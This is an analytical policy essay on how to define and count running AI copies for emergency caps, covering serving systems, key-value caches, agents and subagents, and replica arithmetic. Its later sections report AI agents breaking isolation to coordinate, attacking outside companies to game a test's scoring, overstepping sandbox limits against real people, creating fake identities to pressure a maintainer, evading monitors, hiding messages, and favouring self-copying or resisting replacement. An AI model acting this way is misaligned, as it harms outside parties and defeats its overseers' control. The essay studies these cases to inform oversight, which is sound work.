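# What Counts as a Running Copy When AI Copies Are Capped

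## How AI models are served, and why a running copy is hard to define

A cap on running copies is an emergency limit on how many copies of one AI model may run at once. A government or an AI company would impose one when the model's activity has become dangerous but shutting the model down would do too much damage, or when nobody yet knows enough to justify a shutdown.

Similar limits have already been proposed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting inference, which means running a trained model, as a separate capacity from restricting training. Limits on training come too late if the dangerous model already exists. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) compares some emergency measures to the circuit breakers that halt stock trading in a falling market, because they trigger automatically,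 slow activity down and reset quickly. Its examples include rate limiters on autonomous decision-making inside one facility and emergency controls on computing power across a country. A cap on copies could complement these measures, but its drafters would have to define what counts as one copy.

Running copies of ordinary software are easy to count. If you open a calculator program twice on a laptop, two copies are running, each with its own memory, and the operating system lists both. Companies do not run large AI models that way.

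### One message through a serving system

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and copying the weights copies the model. Running the model requires loading its weights into the memory of accelerators, which are chips, such as GPUs, built for the arithmetic that AI models need. One accelerator often has too little memory. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has about 70 billion weights, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while a standard Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Engineers therefore split the model over several chips, either by slicing every layer or by giving each chip a block of consecutive layers, so no chip in the group can answer a request by itself. A replica is one full set of weights loaded on such a group and ready for requests. The provider, the organisation that runs the replicas and answers requests, may have many of the same model, and a load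 balancer spreads incoming requests among them.

Suppose a user sends a message. The server cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, the units in which a language model reads and writes) and runs them all through the model. At each layer, every token yields two sets of numbers, a key and a value, which the model will need whenever a later token refers back to this one. The server keeps them in a working memory, the key-value cache, so that it need not process the same text again. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size of one request's cache in bytes as

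2 × L × H × D × S × b

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel parts of a layer, each with its own keys and values), D the length of each key or value, S the number of tokens so far and b the bytes per stored number. The 2 is there because keys and values take up space separately. For a model shaped like Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, 8 heads, a length of 128 and two bytes per number, this comes to 320 KiB for every token. A text of 32,000 tokens needs about 10 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte), and one of 128,000 tokens about 40 GiB.

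The model then generates the reply one token at a time. At each step it processes the newest token, reads the whole cache and produces the next token. It adds the new token's key and value to the cache one step later. Because the cache keeps growing, later tokens take more work to produce than earlier ones. For a prompt of S tokens and a reply of T tokens, the server reads a total of TS + T(T − 1)/2 cached positions. By Li and colleagues' calculation, a 32,000-token reply to a 128,000-token prompt moves about 1.5 million gigabytes through memory.

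A server that generated text for one user at a time would waste most of its hardware, since every step has to read the weights from memory whether it serves one text or two hundred. Replicas therefore batch requests, computing the next token for many of them in one pass through the weights. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the serving program vLLM, found that cache memory limited batch size. vLLM stored each cache in small blocks, where earlier systems had reserved one long stretch of memory per request, and achieved two to four times their throughput (work done per second) with no extra delay. Memory is still tight, since a hundred requests of 32,000 tokens each need about 1,000 GiB of cache in total. The number of requests a replica can hold therefore depends heavily on how long the texts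 are.

The batch also changes often. *SUN* (2026) describes continuous batching, the method that recent serving programs share, in which the server adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step. A stream is a request for which a replica is currently producing tokens, and the number of streams can change from one token to the next.

A replica processing a hundred streams can correctly be described as running either one copy of the model or a hundred. It uses one set of weights and advances all the streams in a single pass of arithmetic, but each stream is a separate text that grows independently, and the hundred users may have nothing to do with one another.

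Even the figure of a hundred is somewhat imprecise. If several requests open with identical text, such as a company's standing instructions, the server can point them all at the same blocks of cache, so the streams share part of their working memory. Some providers also use one group of accelerators to read prompts and another to produce replies. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), a study of that arrangement, describes each phase as running on a separate "model instance". By that usage, a single reply passes through two instances, each of which also serves other people.

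### What remains between messages

When the reply is complete, the server may delete the cache. *LLM Inference Serving* (2024) describes servers that deleted it when a user became inactive, to free memory for others, and rebuilt it when the user came back. Providers now keep caches longer. OpenAI keeps an entry for at least 30 minutes by default on its newer models, or 12 hours at a higher price. But the cache is stored on one machine, and heavy traffic can send the next request to a different one. OpenAI does not guarantee that the cache will be available for every request.

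A conversation can continue without the cache. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide to the interface through which programs reach the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the customer's program sends the entire conversation again with every new message. The customer may write the earlier replies in that history, so they need not have come from Claude. One exception to resending the conversation, now in beta, is a "message thread" that the provider stores so that the customer sends only what is new. It expires five minutes after its last request.

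The second message in a conversation may go to a different replica from the one that answered the first. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes what a user talks to as "a series of clones", and compares the server to an agency of identical writers in which whoever is free adds the next line to the script. In its account, the server recomputes the whole history at every turn, though caching now often avoids this. While the user is thinking what to type, the conversation may exist only as text in a file, with no trace of it on any accelerator.

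A conversation's history is text, so it is easy to duplicate. Two requests that carry the same history produce two continuations with a common past, and neither has a better claim to be the original. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability for AI agents, lists such branching among the reasons that counting them is hard. It also raises the question of whether copying an AI means copying the weights, the weights and the standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far.

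### Sessions, agent loops and subagents

A session is one conversation or task history, made up of many requests and perhaps idle between them. When a person types into a chat window, the session has long gaps. But much of the concern about many copies acting at once is about software that keeps a session going without anyone typing.

That software is an agent loop, a program that calls a model, carries out the action specified in the model's output, adds the result to the model's input and calls it again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the program runs it, adds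 the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. This can happen hundreds of times before the user gets an answer. When the prompt grows too long for the model, the program replaces the history with a shorter version and continues.

The version of Codex that Bolin describes runs on the user's own computer, keeps every request stateless, and can send its requests to any server that accepts the same format. The provider receives separate requests with gaps between them, each a little longer than the last until the history is shortened. If a command takes ten minutes to finish, the provider streams no output during that time and may not keep a cache either, but the operator (the person or organisation running the loop) would still say that the agent was running. Some providers run the loop themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a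 service in which the company's servers store each session's history and working files, and the session resumes after a pause. This lets the provider see the whole session instead of only the requests.

An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, each with its own task and history. The root agent is the one started by a person or a schedule. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's coding agent, gives the usual reasons for using subagents. Reading dozens of files would clutter the main history, so a subagent starts with an empty one, reads the files and returns only its findings. Several subagents can also work in parallel. Anthropic has since added "dynamic workflows", in which Claude writes a script that starts many subagents at once, for jobs such as migrating 500 files. With one setting switched on, a single request can lead to several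 workflows in a row. The person who typed the request may not know beforehand how many agents it will take. Agents in the same workflow can read one another's cache when their opening instructions match, so here too their memories overlap.

### What companies mean by an instance

A drafter who wants a technical word for "running copy" will probably settle on "instance". Companies use it already, for quite different things.

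In *Dedicated instances*, the Russian technology company Yandex uses "instance" to mean a model deployed on capacity reserved for one customer. Each instance works on many generations in parallel, and the customer pays for the time it runs, however many tokens it produces. Cloudflare, which runs models for other companies' websites and programs, uses "model instance" in a similar way, and both companies are referring to loaded weights. Each new Cloudflare instance downloads the weights and code it needs when it starts, and more instances start automatically as traffic grows.

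*Limits and quotas*, from the cloud company Gcore, allows each account one "Gclaw instance" during a trial period. That instance is an installed agent, and the model it calls, DeepSeek V4 Flash, runs on Gcore's accelerators. This cap on instances is already in force, but it doesn't limit how many replicas of DeepSeek's weights are loaded to serve those accounts.

Anthropic uses "instance" in two more ways. It describes a managed session as "a running agent instance" and a subagent as "an isolated Claude instance with its own context window" (the text the model can take in at once). A session that starts four subagents is therefore one instance if only the session is counted, and five if its subagents are also counted. Philosophers have not settled the matter either. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers models, instances and conversation threads as rival candidates for what a user is talking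 to.

Different definitions of an instance give very different counts. A provider might have 20 replicas, 2,000 streams and 30,000 open sessions when an emergency order limits it to "no more than 1,000 instances". The provider could run fifty times as many replicas and still comply if an instance is a set of loaded weights, but it would have to close 29,000 sessions if an instance is a session. If the order doesn't define the term, the provider can choose the definition.

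### Five things to count, and three tests

A cap could count replicas, streams or sessions, agents, or subagents. Streams and sessions are grouped because both count the requests that reach a provider. A cap could instead limit throughput, the work done per second, without counting copies.

A single customer of the same 20-replica provider shows how far apart these are. The customer's coding agent has started two subagents, and all three are waiting for slow tests to finish.

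| What the cap counts | What one unit is | The count while all three wait |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas | A full set of weights, loaded and ready | 20, shared with every other customer |
| Streams | A request for which a replica is producing tokens now | 0 |
| Sessions | One conversation or task history | 3, or 1 if the subagents' histories count as part of the first |
| Agents | A loop that a person or a schedule started | 1 |
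| Subagents | An agent that another agent started | 2 |
| Throughput | Tokens, or arithmetic operations, per second | 0 |

The first of three tests for each of these definitions of a running copy is whether it can be measured. Two inspectors who examine the same moment should get the same number, and they need records to count from. A provider has records of its replicas and the requests it receives, but perhaps only the operator knows whether forty requests came from forty agents or from one agent and its subagents.

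A cap can be enforced only if a person or program can refuse the next copy at some point. That point exists if the cap counts requests, and the mechanism can be simple. *Configure request limits for your HyperPod inference model deployment*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a small program in front of the model that counts active requests. Below the limit, it passes a new request on. At the limit, it holds the request for up to 60 seconds if the customer has set up a queue, and returns an error if there is no queue or the queue is full. Enforcement also depends on who controls the limit. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex allows six open agent threads at once by default, but operators can change that number in their own settings file. The setting is useful to operators who want a limit, but it doesn't stop others from running more threads.

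The third and last test is whether lowering the count also lowers the danger. Suppose a government orders a provider to halve its replicas. The provider can pack more requests into each one that remains. Yandex's measurements of its own instances show that, up to a point, adding parallel generations slows each reply but raises the total number of tokens per second. Half the replicas could therefore do much more than half the work, and every agent might still be running, only more slowly. That slowdown would help if the danger is agents acting too fast to oversee. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), for example, includes a requirement to throttle an AI system, or hold back its outputs, whenever it acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and step in. But slowing agents does little about the danger of many agents acting together, so nobody can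 apply the test without first saying which danger the cap is meant to reduce.

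## Deciding which danger the cap is meant to limit

A government that caps copies could be worried about at least six different dangers, and each grows with a different quantity.

### Work done and targets reached

The simplest worry is the total amount of work a model does, such as searching for weaknesses in other people's software. The rate of work is tokens per second multiplied by capability, meaning how much the model gets done per token. At the same speed, a model that solves a problem in 10,000 tokens does five times as much as one that needs 50,000. The number of copies doesn't determine the total, since one fast stream can match several slow ones. An agent with ten times the computation budget still counts as one agent, but it can do more because it can work for longer. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests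 advanced models, showed that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes how difficult a task it can solve.

A government might instead worry about how many targets a model can reach at once. Ten thousand agents that each attack one company may do no more work than a hundred agents that attack the same companies in turn, but they leave the defenders less time to warn each other. A cap aimed at this danger would count only streams that can act, meaning streams whose output a program carries out, for example by running a command or sending an email. It wouldn't count a stream that summarises a document for a reader.

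This quantity tracks the danger only roughly. In one of four incidents that Anthropic assessed in 2026, a single agent running Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 systems downloaded and installed it themselves. Conversely, in another of the incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company.

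### One flaw in every copy

Those four runs had no contact with one another, but all four attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of their exercise. When many people rely on the same weights, copies can make a mistake like this in many places on the same day without communicating.

Research on shared errors mostly compares different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The measure ignores questions that either model got right, so two accurate models don't look alike just because they share correct answers. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed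 a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models tested answered correctly, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Two copies of one model should share even more errors than two different models do, though not every error. Servers usually choose each token partly at random, so identical copies can act differently. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into outside systems, then stopped when it concluded they were real. When researchers re-ran the model from points in the same history, it kept attacking in most cases, so the copies shared a tendency to attack but differed by chance in whether they acted on it.

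This danger depends on how many users, or decisions, rely on the same weights, and a cap on copies barely changes that number. If a provider halves its streams, the same hospitals and banks can still send the same questions and get the same wrong answers, but more slowly. Moving half of these users to a different model would help, but only to a limited extent, because different models often make the same mistake.

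### Copies that coordinate

Some dangers appear only when agents interact. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists collusion, cascading failures and leaks of information between agents, and argues that tests of a single agent cannot predict them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts the failures into three kinds: miscoordination (agents with compatible goals get in each other's way), conflict, and collusion (agents cooperate in ways people don't want). It also names seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. The number of agents is not one of these factors. Several of them probably get worse as agents multiply, but they concern the links between agents and the pressures on them.

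The best evidence of copies coordinating comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended route. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for clues about how OpenAI would score the test. After the attack began, more than 90% of the agents still active on their message board joined it. About 95% of the agents involved ran one unreleased research model, and the rest ran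 GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents divided up the work. One of them handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test so that others could learn from the attempt. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached results even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. The coordination was sometimes clumsy, as when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead.

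The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material. They caught some of those agents' errors and expect that others remain. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the explanation of why the agents behaved as they did. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some cases, so agents without that training might not have cooperated as readily.

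This danger depends on how many agents can communicate. An order to halve OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents could have left all 1,200 running, while closing the channel would have separated them without stopping any. Messages also outlast the agents that write them. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget, and a later group found the message board after most of the first group had stopped. A cap on how many agents run at once wouldn't prevent successive agents from carrying on the same plan. Agents in contact are also hard to count. *Institutional AI* (2026), summarizing the 2025 taxonomy, notes that agents may communicate covertly, for instance by hiding messages in ordinary text.

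### Copies that start copies

Copies might cooperate more readily, or favour making more copies, if they treated one another as a single self. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested part of this idea on five models whose weights anyone can download. They trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. One version learned that it was its weights, another that it was a single running process, and the others that they were their model family, goal or preferences. Hao and Ho removed anything that stated or implied a wish, an intention or a value judgment from the dialogues. They then gave each version multiple-choice scenarios, usually repeating each scenario 64 times. The table shows averages over the five models.

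| What "I" means to the model | Answers that an identical deployment "is me" | Approves being replaced by that deployment | Approves a proposal to copy itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | under 1% | 47% | 15% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 53% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 42% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 43% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 45% |
| One running process | 0% | 11% | 24% |

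Without special training, the models almost never identified with an identical deployment. Versions trained to have an "I" that can exist in many places at once did so much more often. They also approved more copying of themselves, although the copy didn't help with the task and nothing in the training dialogues favoured having more copies. Part of that increase wasn't specific to copying themselves, since approval for copying an unrelated deployment also rose, from 0% to between 13% and 29%.

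A model that identifies with its weights accepts being shut down as long as another copy survives, so it might tolerate a cap, but it might also favour having more copies. A model that identifies with one process approves fewer extra copies but objects far more to being replaced. These results come from choices that models without tools stated in imaginary situations, after one training run per version, so they aren't evidence that any model would resist a real cap or try to copy itself. Cooperation also doesn't seem to require a shared self, since the OpenAI agents worked together across two different models.

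Copies that start copies are dangerous because their number can grow faster than people can respond. Suppose each agent starts two more every ten minutes and none of them stops. One agent becomes 729 in an hour and more than 2,000 ten minutes later. An inspector who counts once an hour would find one agent and then 729. The rate of spawning is the quantity to watch because it determines how long people have to react. A high rate isn't suspicious in itself, since Wijk and colleagues' own analysis agents often managed large nested trees of subagents. Operators can limit such trees directly.

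### More actions than people can review

Even harmless copies can be dangerous to leave running if their overseers cannot tell them from harmful ones. The relevant measure of this danger is the number of actions the copies take per hour, compared with the number that people can check. The OpenAI agents posted an average of about 580 messages and files an hour. At one minute per item, ten people reading around the clock would barely have kept up, and they would have seen only the posts, not the actions behind them.

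Reviewing past activity is no easier. After its own incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first filter that flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person who spent five minutes on each flagged transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 380 years. After an incident of its own, AISI had to scan around 40,000 old transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to the iTnews article *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AI monitors can do much of this reading, but they can make the same mistakes as the model they watch. One type that Anthropic tested would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was a simulation.

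The number of copies is a rough measure of actions per hour, since one agent may act once a minute and another a hundred times. Slowing the agents would also reduce the reviewers' workload.

### The case against counting

Someone could accept all of this and still object that the number of copies is the wrong thing to limit, because the danger depends on which systems a copy has permission to enter, which tools it has and how capable it is. Anthropic's four incidents support this objection. They involved seven runs, each with one agent working alone for 10 to 34 hours, so no cap above zero would have prevented them. A configuration error had left the agents connected to the internet, and Anthropic believes that isolating them would have prevented the incidents. The choice of model also mattered. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about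 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

The July 2026 incident at AISI is a good test of the objection, provided we first check how many agents were involved. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, 19 actions in all. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, which is consistent with AISI's count.

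Ten agents overstepped, but most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented several online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

A cap of fifty agents, or even one at a time, would have left that agent running. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all 19 actions. AISI responded with tighter network controls, live monitoring and better checks on the design of its tasks, and did not propose a limit on the number of agents. Outsiders also could not have counted the agents correctly. The maintainer saw several accounts, all controlled by one agent. Another agent left instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them, so several agents could also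 use the same account.

The behaviour appeared in more than one run and more than one model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less marked behaviour. A cap on one model's copies would not restrict those other models.

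The reply to the objection is that the number of copies multiplies whatever one copy can do. If each run has a probability p of going wrong, then n runs will produce about n × p bad ones. Mythos 5 went wrong in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or about 21%. At that rate, a single run would probably pass without incident, but ten runs would have about a 90% chance of including at least one bad one (1 − 0.79¹⁰). This treats the runs as independent, which isn't quite right, since some agents used what others had left behind. By the same reasoning, replacing a model that misbehaves in 80% of runs with one that misbehaves in 30% lowers the expected number of bad runs as much as cutting the number of runs by five-eighths. Permissions, capability and the number of copies all multiply one another, so a government can limit the danger by reducing whichever it is able to.

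But n in this formula is the total number of runs. AISI could have made its 43 runs one after another and still expected about nine bad ones. A cap on simultaneous copies lowers the total only if the emergency lasts a fixed time and the remaining copies don't work faster.

The number of copies matters most when permissions fail. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents, and Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but both barriers had gaps. Wijk and colleagues attribute the scale of what followed at OpenAI partly to the launch of tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets for several days. The attack on Hugging Face weakened greatly on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time, a day before Hugging Face locked out the rest. This is the nearest thing to a test of suddenly cutting the number of agents, but it is imperfect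 because the main coordinators were among those that stopped and the attack had not turned up what the agents were looking for.

The objection is therefore right about priorities. If a government or company knows which permission creates the danger and can withdraw it, doing so will usually help more than a cap. A cap is useful when nobody knows which permission is responsible, or when withdrawing it would take too long. It will also work better if it counts only the copies that could do the harm, such as agents with internet access. The table pairs each danger with its quantity and the nearest of the units introduced earlier.

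| Danger | Quantity behind it | Nearest unit to count |
|---|---|---|
| Too much work done in total | Tokens per second × capability | Throughput |
| Too many targets reached at once | Streams that can act | Streams, leaving out those that only produce text for a reader |
| Copies coordinating | Agents that can communicate, including through messages left for later agents | Agents and subagents together |
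| One flaw repeated everywhere | Users or decisions that depend on the same weights | None |
| Copies starting copies | New agents per minute | Subagents, counted as they start |
| Human reviewers overwhelmed | Actions per hour, against the number people can check | None exactly; throughput comes closest |

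## Counting model replicas on accelerators

None of the six dangers grows directly with the number of replicas, but a drafter has practical reasons to count them anyway. A replica occupies particular chips in a particular building. The provider's software keeps a list of replicas, and nobody can add one without loading a full set of weights, so the provider can enforce a limit by changing a setting. But a provider can cut its replicas and still do as much work as before, or more.

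### What one replica is

In the simplest case, a replica is one server whose eight accelerators together hold a whole model, so four such servers are four replicas. For this case, a replica can be defined as the smallest group of accelerators that together hold every weight of the model and can produce tokens without using weights stored outside the group. Without the word "smallest", the provider could count all four servers as one replica.

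According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading companies process prompts on one set of machines, generate replies on another, and spread each model over many chips.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the developers of the serving program SGLang, explains how a request moves through such a system. A reading server and a writing server first connect. The writing server reserves memory for the request's cache, the reading server processes the prompt and sends over the finished cache, and the writing server then generates the reply. Both servers need all the weights, so one reply uses two full sets. A provider may have more servers of one kind than of the other, so the drafter can't simply count each pair as one replica. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX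 Articles* describes a single pool of reading servers that supplies two pools of writing servers, one for ordinary requests and one for requests that need very fast replies.

It is safer to count both reading and writing groups, even though the writing groups produce nearly all the output. A reading group already holds all the weights needed to write replies, and a provider can move chips from one job to the other in software.

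Some models, such as DeepSeek-V3, are also hard to fit into the definition. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 separate blocks of weights, called routed experts, but the model uses only eight of them for each token, plus a shared expert that it always uses. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active for each token (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). A provider can therefore put a few experts on each chip and send every token to the chips that hold the ones it needs.

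Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces DeepSeek's account of its service, describes units of 18 servers, or 144 chips, that write the model's output. In each mixture-of-experts layer, every chip holds two routed experts and a copy of the shared expert. That makes 288 places for 256 routed experts, and DeepSeek fills the other 32 with extra copies. The unit has 144 copies of the shared expert, but at least 224 of the routed experts exist only once. It therefore doesn't hold a second complete set of weights and counts as one replica.

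That reasoning leaves a loophole. As LMSYS explains, providers can duplicate the busiest experts several times so that no single chip slows down the rest. A provider could keep adding these copies, and chips to run them, without adding a replica, as long as it kept only one copy of some rarely used expert.

The order must also state which weights count as the same model. Providers often convert weights to a smaller number format, which alters the stored values but usually has little effect on the model's answers. If the converted version counted as a new model, it would get an allowance of its own. A fuller definition would read:

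A replica is the smallest group of accelerators that together hold every weight of the model, in any number format, and can produce tokens without weights stored outside the group. Groups that process prompts and groups that generate replies each count as replicas, but extra copies of part of the model do not.

One of the systems in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* combines three eight-chip units with one sixteen-chip unit. By this definition, it has four replicas, one larger than the others.

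### How many streams fit on a replica

A replica's memory has to hold the weights and the caches of all its streams. The number of streams that fit is therefore roughly

streams per replica = (accelerator memory − weights) ÷ (cache bytes per token × average length)

The average length is the average number of tokens that a stream has in its cache at a given moment, counting the prompt and the reply so far. It is usually higher than the average over all requests, because requests with long replies stay in memory longer.

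A hypothetical server has eight 80 GB chips, or 640 GB of memory in all. It runs a model with 70 billion weights and the same shape as Llama 3.1 70B. Stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, the weights fill 140 GB and leave 500 GB for caches. At 327,680 bytes per token, the cache for an 8,000-token history takes 2.62 GB, so about 190 such caches fit.

| Number format | Average history | Weights | Cache per stream | Streams that fit |
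|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 8,000 tokens | 140 GB | 2.62 GB | about 190 |
| 8-bit | 8,000 tokens | 70 GB | 1.31 GB | about 435 |
| 16-bit | 100,000 tokens | 140 GB | 32.8 GB | about 15 |

The same replica can hold 15 streams or 435, and a count of replicas would be one in either case.

The model's design matters just as much. DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many weights as the invented model, but it compresses its keys and values into one short list of numbers per layer. Zhao and colleagues put its cache at 70,272 bytes per token. If the invented model stored its cache as compactly, its server would hold about 890 streams of 8,000 tokens. Other recent models keep a growing cache in only some of their layers. According to *KV-LTM* (2026), Kimi Linear does so in 7 of its 27 layers and keeps a fixed-size record in the others. For this model, the formula would need an extra term for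 each stream.

The formula also leaves out several things that reduce the number of streams. *Minima-KV* (Kozyrev and Maiboroda, 2026) lists padding, bookkeeping data, reserved memory and temporary workspace. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) cites measurements by Kwon and colleagues in which older servers wasted 60 to 80% of their cache memory, compared with under 4% once servers stored caches in small blocks. With the older method, the invented server would have held 38 to 76 streams instead of 190.

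Shared text has the opposite effect because the server can store it once. If every 8,000-token history opens with the same 6,000 tokens of instructions, each stream needs space only for its own 2,000 tokens, so about 760 streams fit. Servers can also move the caches of paused requests, but not active ones, to ordinary memory or disk. Singh puts the speed of the connection to ordinary memory at about one-fiftieth that of an H100's own memory.

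Finally, the formula gives the number of streams that fit but not their speed. When the invented server is full, each step has to read all 640 GB of weights and caches. Eight H100s together can read at most 26.8 terabytes per second, so a step takes at least 24 milliseconds and no stream can exceed about 42 tokens per second in either number format. The full server could produce up to about 8,000 tokens per second with 16-bit numbers and 18,000 with 8-bit numbers. Real servers are slower because their chips also spend time exchanging results.

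### DeepSeek's service on one day in 2025

DeepSeek has published figures that can be used to try this arithmetic on a real service. They cover the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, so they are old, and they combine two models of the same design, V3 and R1. The service used an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, or 1,814 chips. Over the day it processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, at an average of 20 to 22 output tokens per second for each stream.

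The number of streams is the total writing speed divided by the speed of one stream. The total was 168 billion tokens over 86,400 seconds, or about 1.94 million tokens per second. That is 97,000 streams at 20 tokens per second each, or 88,000 at 22, so about 93,000 streams were in progress on average, or 51 per chip.

The number of replicas is harder to work out. DeepSeek's reading units had four servers each and its writing units had 18, but the company didn't say how many units of each kind it ran. DeepSeek (2025) did report that a server read 73,700 tokens per second or wrote 14,800, which means the day's work needed about 95 reading servers and 131 writing servers, or about 24 reading units and 7 writing units. This estimate is probably close, because the servers add up to 226, almost exactly the published average.

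| How an inspector counts | Replicas |
|---|---|
| Every unit with a full set of weights | about 31 |
| Total servers divided by 22 (one reading unit plus one writing unit) | about 10 |
| Writing units only | about 7 |

All three counts describe the same machines on the same day, and those machines could have supported a much higher count. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 671 GB, which is slightly more than one of these servers holds but fits on two. Grouped in pairs, the 226.75 servers would have made about 113 replicas.

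The memory formula agrees reasonably well with these figures. If all the streams were on the 131 writing servers, each writing chip handled about 88 streams. DeepSeek reported an average cache length of 4,989 tokens. At 70,272 bytes per token, that is 0.35 GB per stream, or about 31 GB per chip. An H800 has 80 GB, so there was room for the chip's share of the weights.

The count also changed during the day. DeepSeek used up to 278 servers at busy times and moved some to research and training at night. A cap based on the peak would have allowed about 23% more servers than one based on the daily average, so an order has to say when the count applies.

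More recent measurements show how widely the number of streams can vary. SemiAnalysis tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on Nvidia's GB300 chips in May 2026 for its report *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. It kept 4,096 requests in the system at once, on 24 to 32 chips. Each request had a prompt of 8,192 tokens and a reply of 1,024, so the model wrote only one-ninth of the tokens in the firm's throughput figures. Dividing one-ninth of the throughput per chip by the speed of one stream gives 65 to 94 streams per chip, each receiving 13 to 18 tokens per second. The other requests were waiting, or the system was still reading their prompts.

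The 2026 system handled 43 to 52 streams per chip at 20 to 22 tokens per second, the speed DeepSeek's users received in 2025. This is close to the earlier figure of 51, but the match is partly a coincidence. The newer chips are far more powerful, but the model is more than twice as large and the histories were longer. The 2026 figures also come from a benchmark with requests of identical size, while DeepSeek's came from real traffic.

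*InferenceX Articles* reports that TileRT, a program built for speed, serves one request at a time on each writing server and reached almost 500 tokens per second on a server with eight chips. Two Chinese companies, Xiaomi and Z.ai, already use it in commercial services. A TileRT server is one replica with one stream, whereas each of DeepSeek's writing units was one replica with about 12,700 streams.

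### Complying without running less

Suppose a provider has ten of the hypothetical eight-chip servers, each running its own replica with 16-bit numbers and 8,000-token histories. Together they hold about 1,900 streams. The government orders the provider to halve its number of replicas.

The provider could join its servers in pairs, so that each replica covers 16 chips. It would then have five replicas, but with one set of weights in each pair instead of two, 140 GB more is available for caches. Each pair can hold about 435 streams, and the five pairs about 2,175, which is 14% more than before the order. For a fixed number of chips, the general rule is

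total streams = (total memory − replicas × weights) ÷ (cache bytes per token × average length)

Every replica that the provider removes makes room for about 53 more streams, as long as its chips stay in use.

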